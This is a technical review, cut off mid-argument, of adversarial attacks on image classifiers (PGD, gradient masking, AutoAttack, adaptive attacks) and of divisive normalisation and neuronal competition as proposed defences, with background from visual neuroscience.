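# Divisive normalisation and neuronal competition as defences against adversarial perturbations in image classifiers

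## Adversarial perturbations and how a defence is tested

An image classifier is a program that gives an image one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". An adversarial perturbation is a change that an attacker makes to the image so that the classifier gives the wrong label. The change is usually too small for a person to notice. One family of proposed defences borrows from neuroscience. Active neurons in the visual cortex damp the activity of their neighbours, and some designers build a similar effect into the layers of an artificial network. In divisive normalisation, the network divides each unit's output by a measure of the activity of a pool of units. Competition is a broader term for any rule by which a strong output lowers or removes weaker ones. Designers hope that small input changes will corrupt a few strong outputs less easily than many weak ones.

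Judging that hope takes some care, because many defences have looked strong in their designers' tests and then collapsed under a better attack.

### Layers, channels and activations

An image classifier receives an image as a grid of numbers, with three per pixel for a colour image (red, green and blue). CIFAR-10, the dataset used for most results in this field, has ten classes and images of 32 by 32 pixels, so each image is 3,072 numbers. ImageNet has larger photographs, usually in 1,000 classes, and MNIST has small greyscale images of handwritten digits.

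A convolutional layer slides a set of small filters over the grid. A filter is a block of weights, often 3 by 3 locations wide and as deep as the layer's input. At every location the layer multiplies the weights by the numbers under them and adds up the products:

$$a_c(i,j) = b_c + \sum_{m}\sum_{u,v} w_c(m,u,v)\,x_m(i+u,\,j+v)$$

Here $x_m$ is the $m$-th input map, $w_c$ holds the weights of filter $c$, and $b_c$ is a learned constant. The output $a_c(i,j)$ is an activation, the number that one unit outputs for a given input. It is large where the image patch resembles the filter. The map of activations that one filter produces across all locations is a channel, so a layer with 64 filters has 64 channels.

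Most networks then apply a ReLU (rectified linear unit), which keeps positive activations and sets negative ones to zero:

$$r = \max(0, a)$$

This is already a kind of threshold, but each unit faces it alone. Its neighbours' activations make no difference.

Batch normalisation, which usually sits between the convolution and the ReLU, puts each channel on a standard scale:

$$\hat a_c = \gamma_c\,\frac{a_c-\mu_c}{\sqrt{\sigma_c^2+\kappa}}+\beta_c$$

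During training, $\mu_c$ and $\sigma_c^2$ are the mean and variance of channel $c$ over a batch of images and all locations. The network learns $\gamma_c$ and $\beta_c$, and $\kappa$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Despite the similar name, batch normalisation differs from divisive normalisation. After training, it uses stored values of $\mu_c$ and $\sigma_c^2$, so it divides channel $c$ by the same number for every test image. In divisive normalisation the divisor depends on the image, and this dependence makes units compete.

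The last layer outputs one score per class, the logit $z_k$. A softmax turns the logits into probabilities, $p_k = e^{z_k}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$. Training adjusts the weights to lower a loss, usually the cross-entropy $-\log p_y$, where $y$ is the correct class.

### Perturbations and budgets

An attacker replaces the image $x$ with $x+\delta$, where $\delta$ is a small perturbation. "Small" usually means within a perturbation budget $\varepsilon$, the largest change the attacker may make, measured in a stated norm. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) lists the customary budgets for pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

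| Norm | What it measures | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | largest change to any single number | 8/255 | 4/255 |
| ℓ2 | square root of the sum of squared changes | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| ℓ1 | sum of the absolute changes | 12 | 40 |

The ℓ∞ budgets are written as fractions of 255 because image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. With an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255, an attacker can change a red value of 120 to anything from 118 to 122. With 8/255, the attacker can change it to anything from 112 to 128, which is about 3% of the full range in either direction. The attacker can change all 3,072 numbers by this much at once. An ℓ2 budget of 0.5 allows the attacker to change one number by half its range, or every number by a little over 2/255. An ℓ1 budget of 12 allows changes to twelve numbers across their whole range, or to all of them by about 1/255.

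*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offers an explanation of why such small changes matter. A perturbation $\delta$ changes the output of a linear unit from $w^\top x$ to $w^\top x + w^\top\delta$. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the attacker's best choice is $\delta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$, which moves every input in the direction that raises the sum. If there are $n$ inputs and the weights have average magnitude $m$, the activation grows by $\varepsilon m n$. With $n = 3072$ and $\varepsilon = 8/255$, it grows by about $96m$, although no input moves by more than about 0.031.

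Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out. If the weights are all about equally large, a random pattern of pluses and minuses typically shifts the sum by $\varepsilon m\sqrt{n}$, about 55 times less than the adversarial perturbation does. A network can therefore classify noisy images correctly and still fail on adversarial ones, and training on noise is a poor defence. When Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on MNIST, a network with ordinary training misclassified 89.4% of their adversarial images, and one trained on random changes of $\pm\varepsilon$ to each pixel still misclassified 86.2%.

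### Projected gradient descent

A real network is not a single dot product, but an attacker can treat it as one locally. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input gives, for each pixel value, the direction in which a small change raises the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues' fast gradient sign method takes one step of size $\varepsilon$ in that direction. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the standard test, takes many smaller steps:

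$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^t, y))\big)$$

For an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 the procedure runs as follows.

1. Add a random change of at most 8/255 to every number in the image.
2. Run the network on the altered image and compute the loss for the correct label.
3. Compute the gradient of that loss with respect to each input number, holding the weights fixed.
4. Move each number by the step size $\alpha$ in the direction of its gradient's sign.
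5. Project, which is the $\Pi$ in the formula: pull back any number that has strayed more than 8/255 from its original value, or outside the range 0 to 1.
6. Go back to step 2, for a set number of rounds.

Suppose a pixel value starts at 120, the random change moves it to 123, and the step size is 2. If the gradient stays positive, the value rises to 125, then 127, then 129, which the projection reduces to 128. It stays there unless the gradient changes sign. The procedure increases the loss, despite the word "descent" in its name. For an ℓ2 budget, the attacker steps along the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length, and the projection shrinks the whole perturbation when its length exceeds the budget.

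Clean accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly without an attack, and robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. Measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on accuracy against all attacks within that budget, because a PGD run can fail to find an adversarial example that exists.

Mądry and colleagues still had some reason to trust PGD. They restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. They conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better. This is plausible for networks whose gradients reliably guide an attack, but a defence can easily make them unreliable.

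### Adversarial training

The same attack can serve as a defence. In adversarial training, the network trains on inputs that an attack has perturbed against its current weights. Mądry and colleagues wrote this as a contest between an inner attacker and an outer trainer:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

PGD approximates the inner maximum, and ordinary training on the resulting images carries out the outer minimisation. On CIFAR-10, with seven PGD steps per training image and a budget of 8/255, their network reached 87.3% clean accuracy and 45.8% robust accuracy under a 20-step attack. The same architecture scored 95.2% on clean images after ordinary training, 7.9 points higher. Robustness also depends on the strength of the training attack. When they trained against the one-step method at large budgets, the network overfitted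 to that method's narrow set of perturbations and had no resistance to PGD.

Current leaderboard scores are far higher than these historical figures, but the method is still the baseline for any new defence. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) note in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that training only on ℓ∞ perturbations gives limited protection under other norms.

### What the attacker knows

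PGD needs the network's gradients, so it belongs to the white-box setting, in which the attacker knows the architecture, the weights and the workings of the defence. If the defence uses random numbers, the attacker knows their distribution but not the particular draw. Black-box attacks make do with less. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, sort attacks by the information they use:

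- Score-based attacks use the class probabilities or logits. The attacker tries small changes, watches the scores move, and estimates the gradient numerically.
- Transfer attacks use a substitute network. The attacker trains it on similar data, perturbs images against it, and relies on the fact that adversarial examples often fool other networks too.
- Decision-based attacks use only the final label. Brendel and colleagues' own Boundary Attack starts from an image that the network already gets wrong, then takes random steps towards the original image, keeping only those after which the label is still wrong.

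An attack can be strong even when it uses only the network's predicted label. On an undefended CIFAR-10 network, the Boundary Attack, which works this way, found perturbations with a median squared size of 5.6 × 10⁻⁶ per pixel value, compared with 5.8 × 10⁻⁶ for DeepFool, a good gradient-based attack.

A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so it should do at least as well. This holds for Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, whose accuracy was 50.0% under seven-step PGD on its own gradients, 64.2% when the perturbations came from an independently trained copy, and 86.0% when they came from a copy with ordinary training. If a black-box attack lowers accuracy more than a white-box attack does, something is wrong with the gradients.

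### Gradient masking

Gradient masking makes a network appear robust because its gradients mislead the attacker, even though adversarial examples still exist. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) distinguishes this from true robustness, in which the decision boundary lies farther from the image. Masking changes only the direction of the gradient and leaves the boundary where it was.

Athalye and colleagues found this in seven of nine defences from a single conference, ICLR 2018. Their attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partially. They also listed warning signs that a reader can look for in any robustness table:

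- one-step attacks beat iterative ones;
- black-box attacks beat white-box ones;
- random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss;
- a larger budget doesn't make the attack more successful;
- an attack with no budget at all fails to reach 100% success.

They traced masking to three causes: non-differentiable operations, randomness, and very deep repeated computation, which makes gradients explode or vanish. The first two have remedies that are now standard. For the third, they changed the variables being optimised.

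For operations with no useful derivative, the attacker substitutes a smooth function on the backward pass. (The technical name is backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA.) Consider a layer that outputs $a$ when $a$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$ and zero otherwise. Below the threshold its slope is exactly zero, so the gradient carries no hint that a slightly larger input would switch the unit on. The attacker runs the network forward with the real threshold, then computes the gradient as if the layer were something like

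$$g(a) = \frac{a}{1+e^{-s(a-\tau)}}$$

which rises steeply but smoothly near $\tau$, with $s$ setting the steepness. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong but usually good enough over many steps. For a filter that cleans up the input image, the identity function often suffices as the substitute. Keeping the real layer on the forward pass matters: Athalye and colleagues found that substituting in both directions worked far less well, or not at all.

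For a network with random parts, the attacker averages gradients over the randomness, a method known as expectation over transformation (EOT):

$$G = \frac{\nabla_x L(x,y;r_1)+\dots+\nabla_x L(x,y;r_n)}{n}$$

Each $r_i$ is a fresh draw of the random numbers, and the average $G$ replaces the single gradient in PGD. A single gradient may point in almost any direction, but the average of a hundred gradients points in a direction that works against most draws. Averaging also helps against deterministic networks with a jagged loss surface, where the attacker averages the gradients at random points near the image. SecML-Torch's *Defeating Noisy Gradients*, a programming tutorial, demonstrates this on k-WTA, an activation function that keeps the $k$ largest values of a layer and sets the rest to zero.

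### AutoAttack

Masking can also creep in without any exotic layer. When a network is extremely confident, $p_y$ is so close to 1 that the gradient of the cross-entropy rounds to zero, and PGD has nothing to follow. Multiplying all logits by a large constant produces this effect without changing a single decision. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, blamed this, along with badly chosen step sizes, for many inflated results. Their answer was AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks with no settings to tune:

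- APGD-CE is PGD on the cross-entropy loss with an automatic step size. The step starts at $2\varepsilon$ and halves when progress stalls, and the search then resumes from the best point so far.
- Targeted APGD-DLR aims at nine wrong classes in turn, using a loss based on a ratio of logit differences. Rescaling the logits leaves the ratio unchanged.
- Targeted FAB looks for the smallest perturbation that crosses the decision boundary, again for nine target classes.
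- Square Attack is a score-based black-box attack. It runs a random search of up to 5,000 queries and uses no gradients at all.

The untargeted version of the ratio loss is

$$\mathrm{DLR} = \frac{z_w - z_y}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

where $z_w$ is the highest logit of any wrong class, and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest logits overall. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

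AutoAttack uses several attacks because a defence can withstand one and still fail against another. One CIFAR-10 network in Croce and Hein's tests had 93.52% clean accuracy and 89.48% accuracy under APGD-CE, but 0% under targeted APGD-DLR. Across 49 deterministic models from published defences, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper for all but one, and the drop exceeded ten percentage points for 13.

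RobustBench, the main public leaderboard, still bases its ranking on AutoAttack. Scionis and colleagues object to testing each model at a single perturbation budget $\varepsilon$. Robust accuracy falls faster in some models than in others as $\varepsilon$ grows, so the ranking can change with the budget. When they varied the ℓ2 budget on CIFAR-10, 17 of 20 defences moved by five or more places. A defence's robust accuracy at 2/255 is therefore a poor predictor of how it would rank at 8/255.

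### Why a defence must face an adaptive attack

Croce and Hein offered AutoAttack as a minimal test, and passing it is not enough to show that a defence is robust. A defence called Ensemble Everything Everywhere combines predictions from several layers and several noisy image resolutions, partly on biological grounds. It kept 61.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, without adversarial training. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) then built an adaptive attack, meaning one designed for the specific defence with full knowledge of how it works. Plain PGD with 500 steps reduced accuracy to 54.0%. They suspected that the unusual rule for combining the layers' predictions was hindering the attack, so they attacked a copy that used a simple average and transferred the results to the original, which reduced accuracy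 to 32.6%. Averaging gradients over the noise lowered it to 27.5%, and more steps, more averaging and a different loss lowered it to 11.3%. The test used only 100 images, but a fall of fifty points is far larger than the sampling error.

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) picked thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences, including k-WTA, and circumvented all of them without needing a new technique. They succeeded even though the designers of almost all thirteen had run adaptive tests of their own. By their account, the share of defences with such tests had risen from near zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020.

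The mistakes were mostly methodological. Designers often reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. Others maximised a loss that was a bad proxy for misclassification, so even a perfect optimiser could have failed. Several claimed that their defence strengthened adversarial training, but the combination was weaker than adversarial training alone. Tramèr and colleagues' successful attacks were usually simpler than those in the original papers. They allowed that some versions of the underlying ideas might improve robustness, but argued that such a claim needs a strong adaptive test.

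A defence fails if a single attack works, so its designer has to argue that none does. The designer's own failed attacks are weak evidence for this, because the designer has little reason to keep trying. Adaptive attacks can now be partly automated. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) set agents built on large language models to break published defences from their code, and the best ensemble broke 37% of them. The agents ran on models from mid-2025 or earlier, so the share is probably higher today. Tramèr and colleagues' claim that nobody could automate adaptive attacks, which they based on finding no single strategy that worked on all thirteen defences, therefore looks too strong.

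Attacks can also contain errors. In the first version of their evaluation, Zhang and colleagues chained several attack stages and measured each stage's budget from the previous stage's output, so the total perturbation could grow to several times the limit. Stanislav Fort, one of the defence's designers, found the bug. The corrected attack saves its adversarial images to disk, and a separate script tests them against the original defence and data.

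## Normalisation and competition in the brain and in early image networks, 1982 to 2017

Divisive normalisation began as a model of neurons in the visual cortex, meant to explain recordings from animals. Engineers later copied it into image networks to improve accuracy, not security.

### Responses that a weighted sum can't explain

The primary visual cortex (V1) is the first area of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes. Many of its neurons, the simple cells, respond most strongly to an edge or bar at one orientation in one small part of the visual field. In the long-standing linear model, a simple cell adds up the light intensities in its patch, each multiplied by a positive or negative weight. A convolutional filter applied at one location does the same calculation. Since a neuron can't fire at a negative rate, modellers set negative sums to zero, as a ReLU does.

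Experimenters test these cells with gratings, patterns of light and dark stripes. A grating's contrast runs from 0% for uniform grey to 100% when the dark stripes are fully black. If the contrast doubles, a weighted sum doubles too, but the responses of real cells level off. A grating tilted away from the cell's preferred orientation evokes a weaker response, which levels off at the same contrast even though the cell is firing well below its maximum rate. The levelling off therefore can't be explained by the cell reaching that maximum.

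Masking is the other problem for the linear model. A horizontal grating may evoke no response on its own from a cell that prefers vertical ones, yet adding it to a vertical grating lowers the cell's response. Neuroscientists call this cross-orientation suppression. The linear model predicts no change.

### Heeger's equation

Heeger (1992), in *Normalization of cell responses in cat striate cortex*, proposed that the cells inhibit one another, so that each response depends on the activity of many cells. (Striate cortex is another name for V1.) Heeger (1993), in *Modeling Simple-Cell Direction Selectivity With Normalized, Half-Squared, Linear Operators*, restated the model in three stages. Without the time dimension, they are:

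$$L_i=\sum_{x,y} w_i(x,y)\,I(x,y),\qquad A_i=\max(0,L_i)^2,\qquad R_i=K\,\frac{A_i}{\sigma^2+\sum_j A_j}$$

Here $I(x,y)$ is the light intensity at a point, $w_i$ is the set of weights for cell $i$, and $L_i$ is the sum of the intensities weighted by $w_i$. $A_i$ is the cell's drive, its response before normalisation. $R_i$ is the normalised response and $K$ is its upper limit. The sum in the divisor runs over a large pool of cells with different preferences, including cell $i$. The constant $\sigma$ prevents division by zero and sets the contrast at which responses start to level off.

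Heeger's simulations used $K=1$ and $\sigma=0.1$. For a drifting grating, the pool's total drive is proportional to the square of the contrast $c$, so it equals $c^2$ in suitable units. Suppose a cell preferring vertical gratings contributes 40% of that total when the grating is vertical and nothing when it is horizontal.

| Image | Drive of the "vertical" cell | Divisor | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
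| Vertical grating, 10% contrast | 0.004 | 0.01 + 0.01 | 0.20 |
| Vertical grating, 50% | 0.100 | 0.01 + 0.25 | 0.38 |
| Vertical 10% plus horizontal 50% | 0.004 | 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.25 | 0.015 |
| Vertical 50% plus horizontal 10% | 0.100 | 0.01 + 0.25 + 0.01 | 0.37 |

Raising the contrast from 10% to 50% multiplies the cell's drive by 25 but doesn't quite double its response. The response of a second cell, which contributes only 10% of the pool's total, rises from 0.05 to about 0.10. Both cells level off at the same contrast, and the ratio between their responses stays at four to one.

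The mask, here a horizontal grating, adds nothing to the numerator and a good deal to the divisor. A strong mask therefore nearly abolishes the response to a faint vertical grating, while a faint mask hardly affects the response to a strong one. This asymmetry later attracted designers of defences, because an adversarial perturbation is a faint pattern on top of a stronger one. But under the equation, a faint pattern is not suppressed in this way where the pool has little other activity. In a blank part of the image, a grating at 10% contrast already evokes about half the response of one at 100%.

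### A general form, and the case for a canonical computation

Later models use a more flexible version of the equation:

$$R_j=\gamma\,\frac{D_j^{\,n}}{\sigma^n+\sum_k \alpha_{jk}D_k^{\,n}}$$

$D_j$ is the input that drives neuron $j$, $\gamma$ scales the response, and $\alpha_{jk}$ is the weight of neuron $k$ in the pool of neuron $j$. The pool usually covers a wider area than the neuron responds to. This accounts for surround suppression, in which a pattern outside the neuron's own area lowers its response.

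The exponent $n$ averages about 2 in V1 and controls how strongly neurons compete. If two neurons have drives of 2 and 1, equal weights and a negligible $\sigma$, they produce 67% and 33% of the total response with $n=1$, 80% and 20% with $n=2$, and 99.6% and 0.4% with $n=8$. If their drives are equal, each produces half of the total at any $n$.

By the early 2010s, neuroscientists had fitted this equation to responses in many systems besides V1. In the fruit fly, an odour that does not drive a neuron still suppresses its response to an odour that does, and the response curves have the same form as those for gratings. Background light shifts the responses of a turtle's photoreceptors in the same way. In macaques, neurons that encode the reward for an eye movement respond less when the alternatives are worth more. These findings led to the proposal that normalisation is a canonical computation,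 one that the brain repeats in many places for different purposes. The recent theoretical paper *Hierarchical neural circuit theory of normalization and inter-areal communication* extends the list to working memory and decision-making.

The proposal specifies the arithmetic but not the circuit that performs it. Blocking inhibition with a drug greatly reduces masking in the fly's olfactory system, but blocking one main class of inhibitory receptor in V1 leaves contrast saturation and cross-orientation suppression intact. *Hierarchical neural circuit theory of normalization and inter-areal communication* favours a different mechanism for the cortex, in which feedback loops amplify weak inputs more than strong ones.

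Researchers agree less on which neurons belong in the normalisation pool. In Heeger's simulations, cells that differed only in preferred orientation all had the same divisor. *Learning divisive normalization in primary visual cortex* instead estimated the pool from recordings of neurons in macaques viewing natural images, and found that neurons with similar preferred orientations contributed most to each other's divisors.

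The presence of normalisation in many parts of the brain does not show what it is for, either. The machine-learning paper *Normalizing the Normalizers* (Ren, Liao and colleagues, 2016) lists the roles that theorists have proposed, including greater sensitivity, invariant coding, less redundancy and winner-take-all selection. It does not list resistance to an adversary. If anything, greater sensitivity to small changes would work against such resistance.

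### Winner-take-all circuits

A winner-take-all circuit picks out the largest of its inputs. Stephen Grossberg analysed circuits of this kind in a 1973 paper, reprinted in 1982. Majani, Erlanson and Abu-Mostafa (1988), in *On the K-Winners-Take-All Network*, generalised the idea to the $K$ largest of $N$ numbers. Every unit in their network inhibits every other with equal strength, and the state $u_i$ of unit $i$ changes over time as

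$$C\,\frac{du_i}{dt}=-\lambda u_i+(a+1)\,g(u_i)-\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{N} g(u_j)-(2K-N)\Big)$$

$C$ sets the speed of the change, $\lambda=N-1+|a|$ is the rate at which a state decays, and $a$, between −1 and 1, is the strength of a unit's connection to itself. The function $g$ is an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1, so a unit's output is near +1 if it is winning and near −1 if it is losing.

The bracket is zero when there are exactly $K$ winners, because the outputs then add up to $K-(N-K)=2K-N$. If there are too many winners, the sum is too high and the bracket pushes every unit down by the same amount, and if there are too few, it pushes them all up. Majani and colleagues proved that the units always stay in the same order, and that when $g$ is steep enough, the units with the $K$ largest starting values end up positive and the rest negative. In their example with $K=2$, the starting values (0.3,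 −0.4, 0.7, 0.1) end with the signs (+, −, +, −).

All the winners settle at one shared value, so the final state shows which inputs were largest but not by how much. The k-WTA activation function, which researchers later tried as a defence, instead keeps the winners' original values. The circuit subtracts where Heeger's model divides, but the two are closely related. Majani and colleagues note that a single shared signal, the negated sum of all outputs, can replace the $N^2$ separate connections, much as one pooled divisor can serve many cells.

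### Sparse coding

Heeger's model takes the cells' weights as given. Sparse coding tries to explain where they come from. Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996), started from the assumption that a few elements out of a large set are enough to describe any natural image. They looked for the set that makes this work best. Up to constants, the objective is to minimise

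$$E=\tfrac12\Big\|x-\sum_i a_i\phi_i\Big\|^2+\lambda\sum_i S(a_i)$$

where $x$ is an image patch, each $\phi_i$ is a small pattern called a basis function, and $a_i$ is the activation that says how much of the pattern to use. The left-hand term measures the error in rebuilding the patch. The right-hand term is a penalty for spreading activity over many units, and $\lambda$ sets its weight.

Olshausen and Field tried three penalties, $|a|$, $\log(1+a^2)$ and $-e^{-a^2}$, with similar results. The penalty favours sparse activations. For example, the pairs (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) have almost the same sum of squares, but under $|a|$ the first has a penalty of 1 and the second 1.42.

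For each patch, the activations follow the slope of $E$ downhill:

$$\frac{da_i}{dt}\propto b_i-\sum_j C_{ij}a_j-\lambda S'(a_i)$$

Here $b_i$ measures how well pattern $i$ matches the patch, and $C_{ij}$ measures how much patterns $i$ and $j$ overlap. The middle term creates competition. An active unit suppresses others in proportion to their overlap with it, so two units with similar patterns don't both describe the same edge. The penalty $|a|$ also creates a threshold. A unit whose pattern has length 1 and overlaps with no other pattern settles at $b_i-\lambda$ if $b_i$ exceeds $\lambda$, and at exactly zero if $b_i$ lies between $-\lambda$ and $\lambda$.

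After each batch of patches, the algorithm adjusts the patterns themselves to reduce the average of $E$. Olshausen and Field trained 192 patterns on 16-by-16-pixel patches from ten landscape photographs of the American Northwest. After about 400,000 presentations, most patterns had become small, oriented stripes at various scales, much like the preferred stimuli of simple cells. The code reconstructed the patches with a mean squared error of 10% of the image variance.

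The follow-up paper, *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (Olshausen and Field, 1997), concentrated on codes with more patterns than the input has effective dimensions. The patterns must then overlap, and the penalty determines which of several possible descriptions the network uses.

Sparse coding and divisive normalisation are compatible accounts of V1, even though they look like rivals. In *Relating sparse and predictive coding to divisive normalization*, Lian and Burkitt (2025) treat the slope of the sparsity penalty as each neuron's way of regulating its own activity. They reproduced several forms of divisive normalisation by changing the shape of the penalty. Their network, trained on natural images, learned simple cells whose responses level off as contrast increases, although it contains no explicit division.

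### Normalisation in image networks

Engineers adopted the division long before they worried about attacks. In 2009 Kevin Jarrett and colleagues built networks with two stages of filters and found, by Ren and colleagues' account, that a combination of nonlinearities, normalisation and pooling improved object recognition. Their local contrast normalisation subtracts from each activation a weighted mean over nearby locations in all channels, giving $v$, and then computes

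$$y=\frac{v}{\max(c,s)}$$

where $s$ is the local standard deviation and $c$ is a floor that keeps the division from magnifying nearly uniform regions.

AlexNet, the network whose win in the 2012 ImageNet competition started the boom in deep learning, used a simpler scheme called local response normalisation. After the ReLU, it divides each activation by a measure of the activity in neighbouring channels at the same location:

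$$r'_c=\frac{r_c}{\Big(k+\alpha\sum_{m=c-2}^{c+2} r_m^2\Big)^{\beta}}$$

with $k=2$, $\alpha=10^{-4}$ and $\beta=0.75$. The order of the channels is arbitrary, so which units compete is a matter of chance at the start of training. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, who built AlexNet, reported that the step lowered the error of the network's top guess by 1.4 percentage points.

The strength of this competition depends on the scale of the activations. If all five are 10, the sum raises the divisor by only about 2%, from 1.68 to 1.71. If all five are 100, the divisor is 4.30. Ren and colleagues point out that AlexNet's activations can differ by several orders of magnitude between layers. The same constants can therefore produce almost no competition in one layer and a lot in another.

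### One formula, different pools

By 2016 batch normalisation had become the usual choice, and layer normalisation, which uses all the units of a layer for a single input, had just appeared. Ren and colleagues showed that both fit the same template as divisive normalisation. For unit $j$, with $z_j$ as its activation before normalisation and $y_j$ as the result:

$$v_j=z_j-\mathrm{mean}_A(z),\qquad y_j=\frac{v_j}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\mathrm{mean}_B(v^2)}}$$

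Each mean runs over a pool of units. Pool $A$ supplies the mean to subtract, and pool $B$ supplies the divisor.

| Scheme | Units in the pool | $\sigma$ in the usual version |
|---|---|---|
| Batch normalisation | same channel, all locations, all images in the batch | 0 |
| Layer normalisation | all channels and locations, one image | 0 |
| Divisive normalisation | all channels at nearby locations, one image | 0 or more |

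The constant $\sigma$ limits how much normalisation amplifies small differences. Suppose the activations around a location differ from their mean by ±0.01. With $\sigma=0$, division by the local average turns these differences into ±1. With $\sigma=0.1$, they become about ±0.1. A local scheme without the constant would therefore amplify faint patterns in flat parts of an image, which a defence should avoid.

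Batch normalisation fits the template only during training. Afterwards, stored averages replace the pool, and these create no competition. Layer normalisation keeps its pool at test time, as divisive normalisation does.

Ren and colleagues tested the schemes on a small network with three convolutional layers, normalising before each ReLU. They also tried adding a sparsity penalty to the training loss, proportional to the average of $|v_j|$, which is the $|a|$ penalty from sparse coding in a new place. None of their tests involved an attack. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

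| Scheme | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| No normalisation | 75.7 | 44.1 |
| Batch, standard | 78.1 | 48.1 |
| Batch, with $\sigma$ and penalty | 81.8 | 51.6 |
| Layer, standard | 72.1 | 42.5 |
| Layer, with $\sigma$ and penalty | 80.9 | 49.6 |
| Divisive, with $\sigma$ | 80.6 | 48.9 |
| Divisive, with $\sigma$ and penalty | 81.2 | 50.7 |

(CIFAR-100 has images of the same size as CIFAR-10, in 100 classes.) With both $\sigma$ and the penalty added, the three schemes' accuracies on CIFAR-10 are within a percentage point of each other, so the choice of pool made little difference there. The additions had a much larger effect. Adding $\sigma$ to layer normalisation raised its accuracy from 72.1% to 80.8%, and the penalty alone raised it to 79.9%. The penalty also raised the accuracy of the network without normalisation by more than two points.

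Divisive normalisation had clearer successes outside classification. Ren and colleagues measured language models by perplexity, for which lower is better. An LSTM, a type of recurrent network, scored 115.7 without normalisation, 123.2 with standard batch normalisation and 102.2 with divisive normalisation plus the penalty. Layer normalisation with both additions did about as well, at 101.7. At sharpening low-resolution images, batch normalisation did badly, and divisive normalisation slightly beat the unnormalised network.

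### Why batch normalisation became the default

Batch normalisation did better in the much deeper networks that image classification was moving to. On ResNet-32, a 32-layer network, Ren and colleagues got 92.6% on CIFAR-10 and 69.8% on CIFAR-100 with batch normalisation, against 91.3% and 66.6% with their best divisive version. They hadn't tuned the divisive version's settings, so tuning might have closed some of the gap. But the ResNet design already included batch normalisation and trained poorly, if at all, without it, so any replacement had to beat it in a network designed to use it.

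Batch normalisation had also become popular because it cut training time. Its main weakness is that its averages are unreliable when batches are small, but this rarely hurts image classification, where batches can be large. AlexNet's local response normalisation had meanwhile lost its appeal. When tested in VGG, a deeper ImageNet network from 2014, it used memory and time without improving accuracy.

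Divisive normalisation also takes more computation than batch normalisation after training. Once its averages are fixed, batch normalisation only multiplies each channel by one constant and adds another, so an engineer can fold both constants into the weights of the preceding convolution and remove the step. Divisive normalisation has to stay in the network because its divisor changes with every image.

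## Why sparse activations were expected to resist perturbations, 2018 to 2021

By 2018 batch normalisation had replaced local competition in image networks, but adversarial perturbations gave designers a new reason to bring it back. A small perturbation can change each activation only by a limited amount, so a network that relied on a few large activations and ignored the many small ones might discard much of the attacker's effect. This idea is weakest for activations near the cut-off between large and small, because a small change can push them across it.

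### How far a perturbation can move one filter

Take a filter with $D$ weights, scaled so that their squares add up to 1 (unit norm). As for any linear unit, a perturbation $\delta$ changes its output by $w^\top\delta$. Under an ℓ∞ budget of $\varepsilon$,

$$|w^\top\delta|\;\le\;\sum_{i=1}^{D}|w_i|\,|\delta_i|\;\le\;\varepsilon\sum_{i=1}^{D}|w_i|\;=\;\varepsilon\|w\|_1\;\le\;\varepsilon\sqrt{D}$$

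With the sign perturbation that Goodfellow and colleagues described, an attacker can change the filter's response by up to $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$, where the ℓ1 norm $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the filter's $D$ weights. If the squares of the weights add up to 1, this sum is largest when every weight has the same size, $1/\sqrt{D}$. The sum is then $\sqrt{D}$, so the change is at most $\varepsilon\sqrt{D}$.

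A first-layer filter that covers 3 by 3 pixels in three colours has $D = 27$, and $\sqrt{27}\approx 5.20$. At $\varepsilon = 2/255 \approx 0.0078$, an attacker can move its output by at most 0.041, and at $\varepsilon = 8/255$ by at most 0.163. If the filter had all its weight on a single input, its output would move by only 0.0078 at $\varepsilon = 2/255$, so compact filters are harder to disturb.

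The limit is the same for strong and weak activations. A change of 0.041 is 4% of an activation of 1.00, but 82% of an activation of 0.05. The calculation applies only to the first layer, where the inputs are pixel values. Deeper layers receive activations that the attacker has already changed, possibly by much more than $\varepsilon$.

### The argument and its premises

The case for sparse activations runs as follows.

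1. The attacker can move a first-layer activation by at most $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$, however large the activation is.
2. In an ordinary network most activations are weak, and the next layer adds up the changes to all of them.
3. A few strong activations carry most of the information about the class.
4. Setting the weak activations to zero therefore removes much of the perturbation and little of the information.

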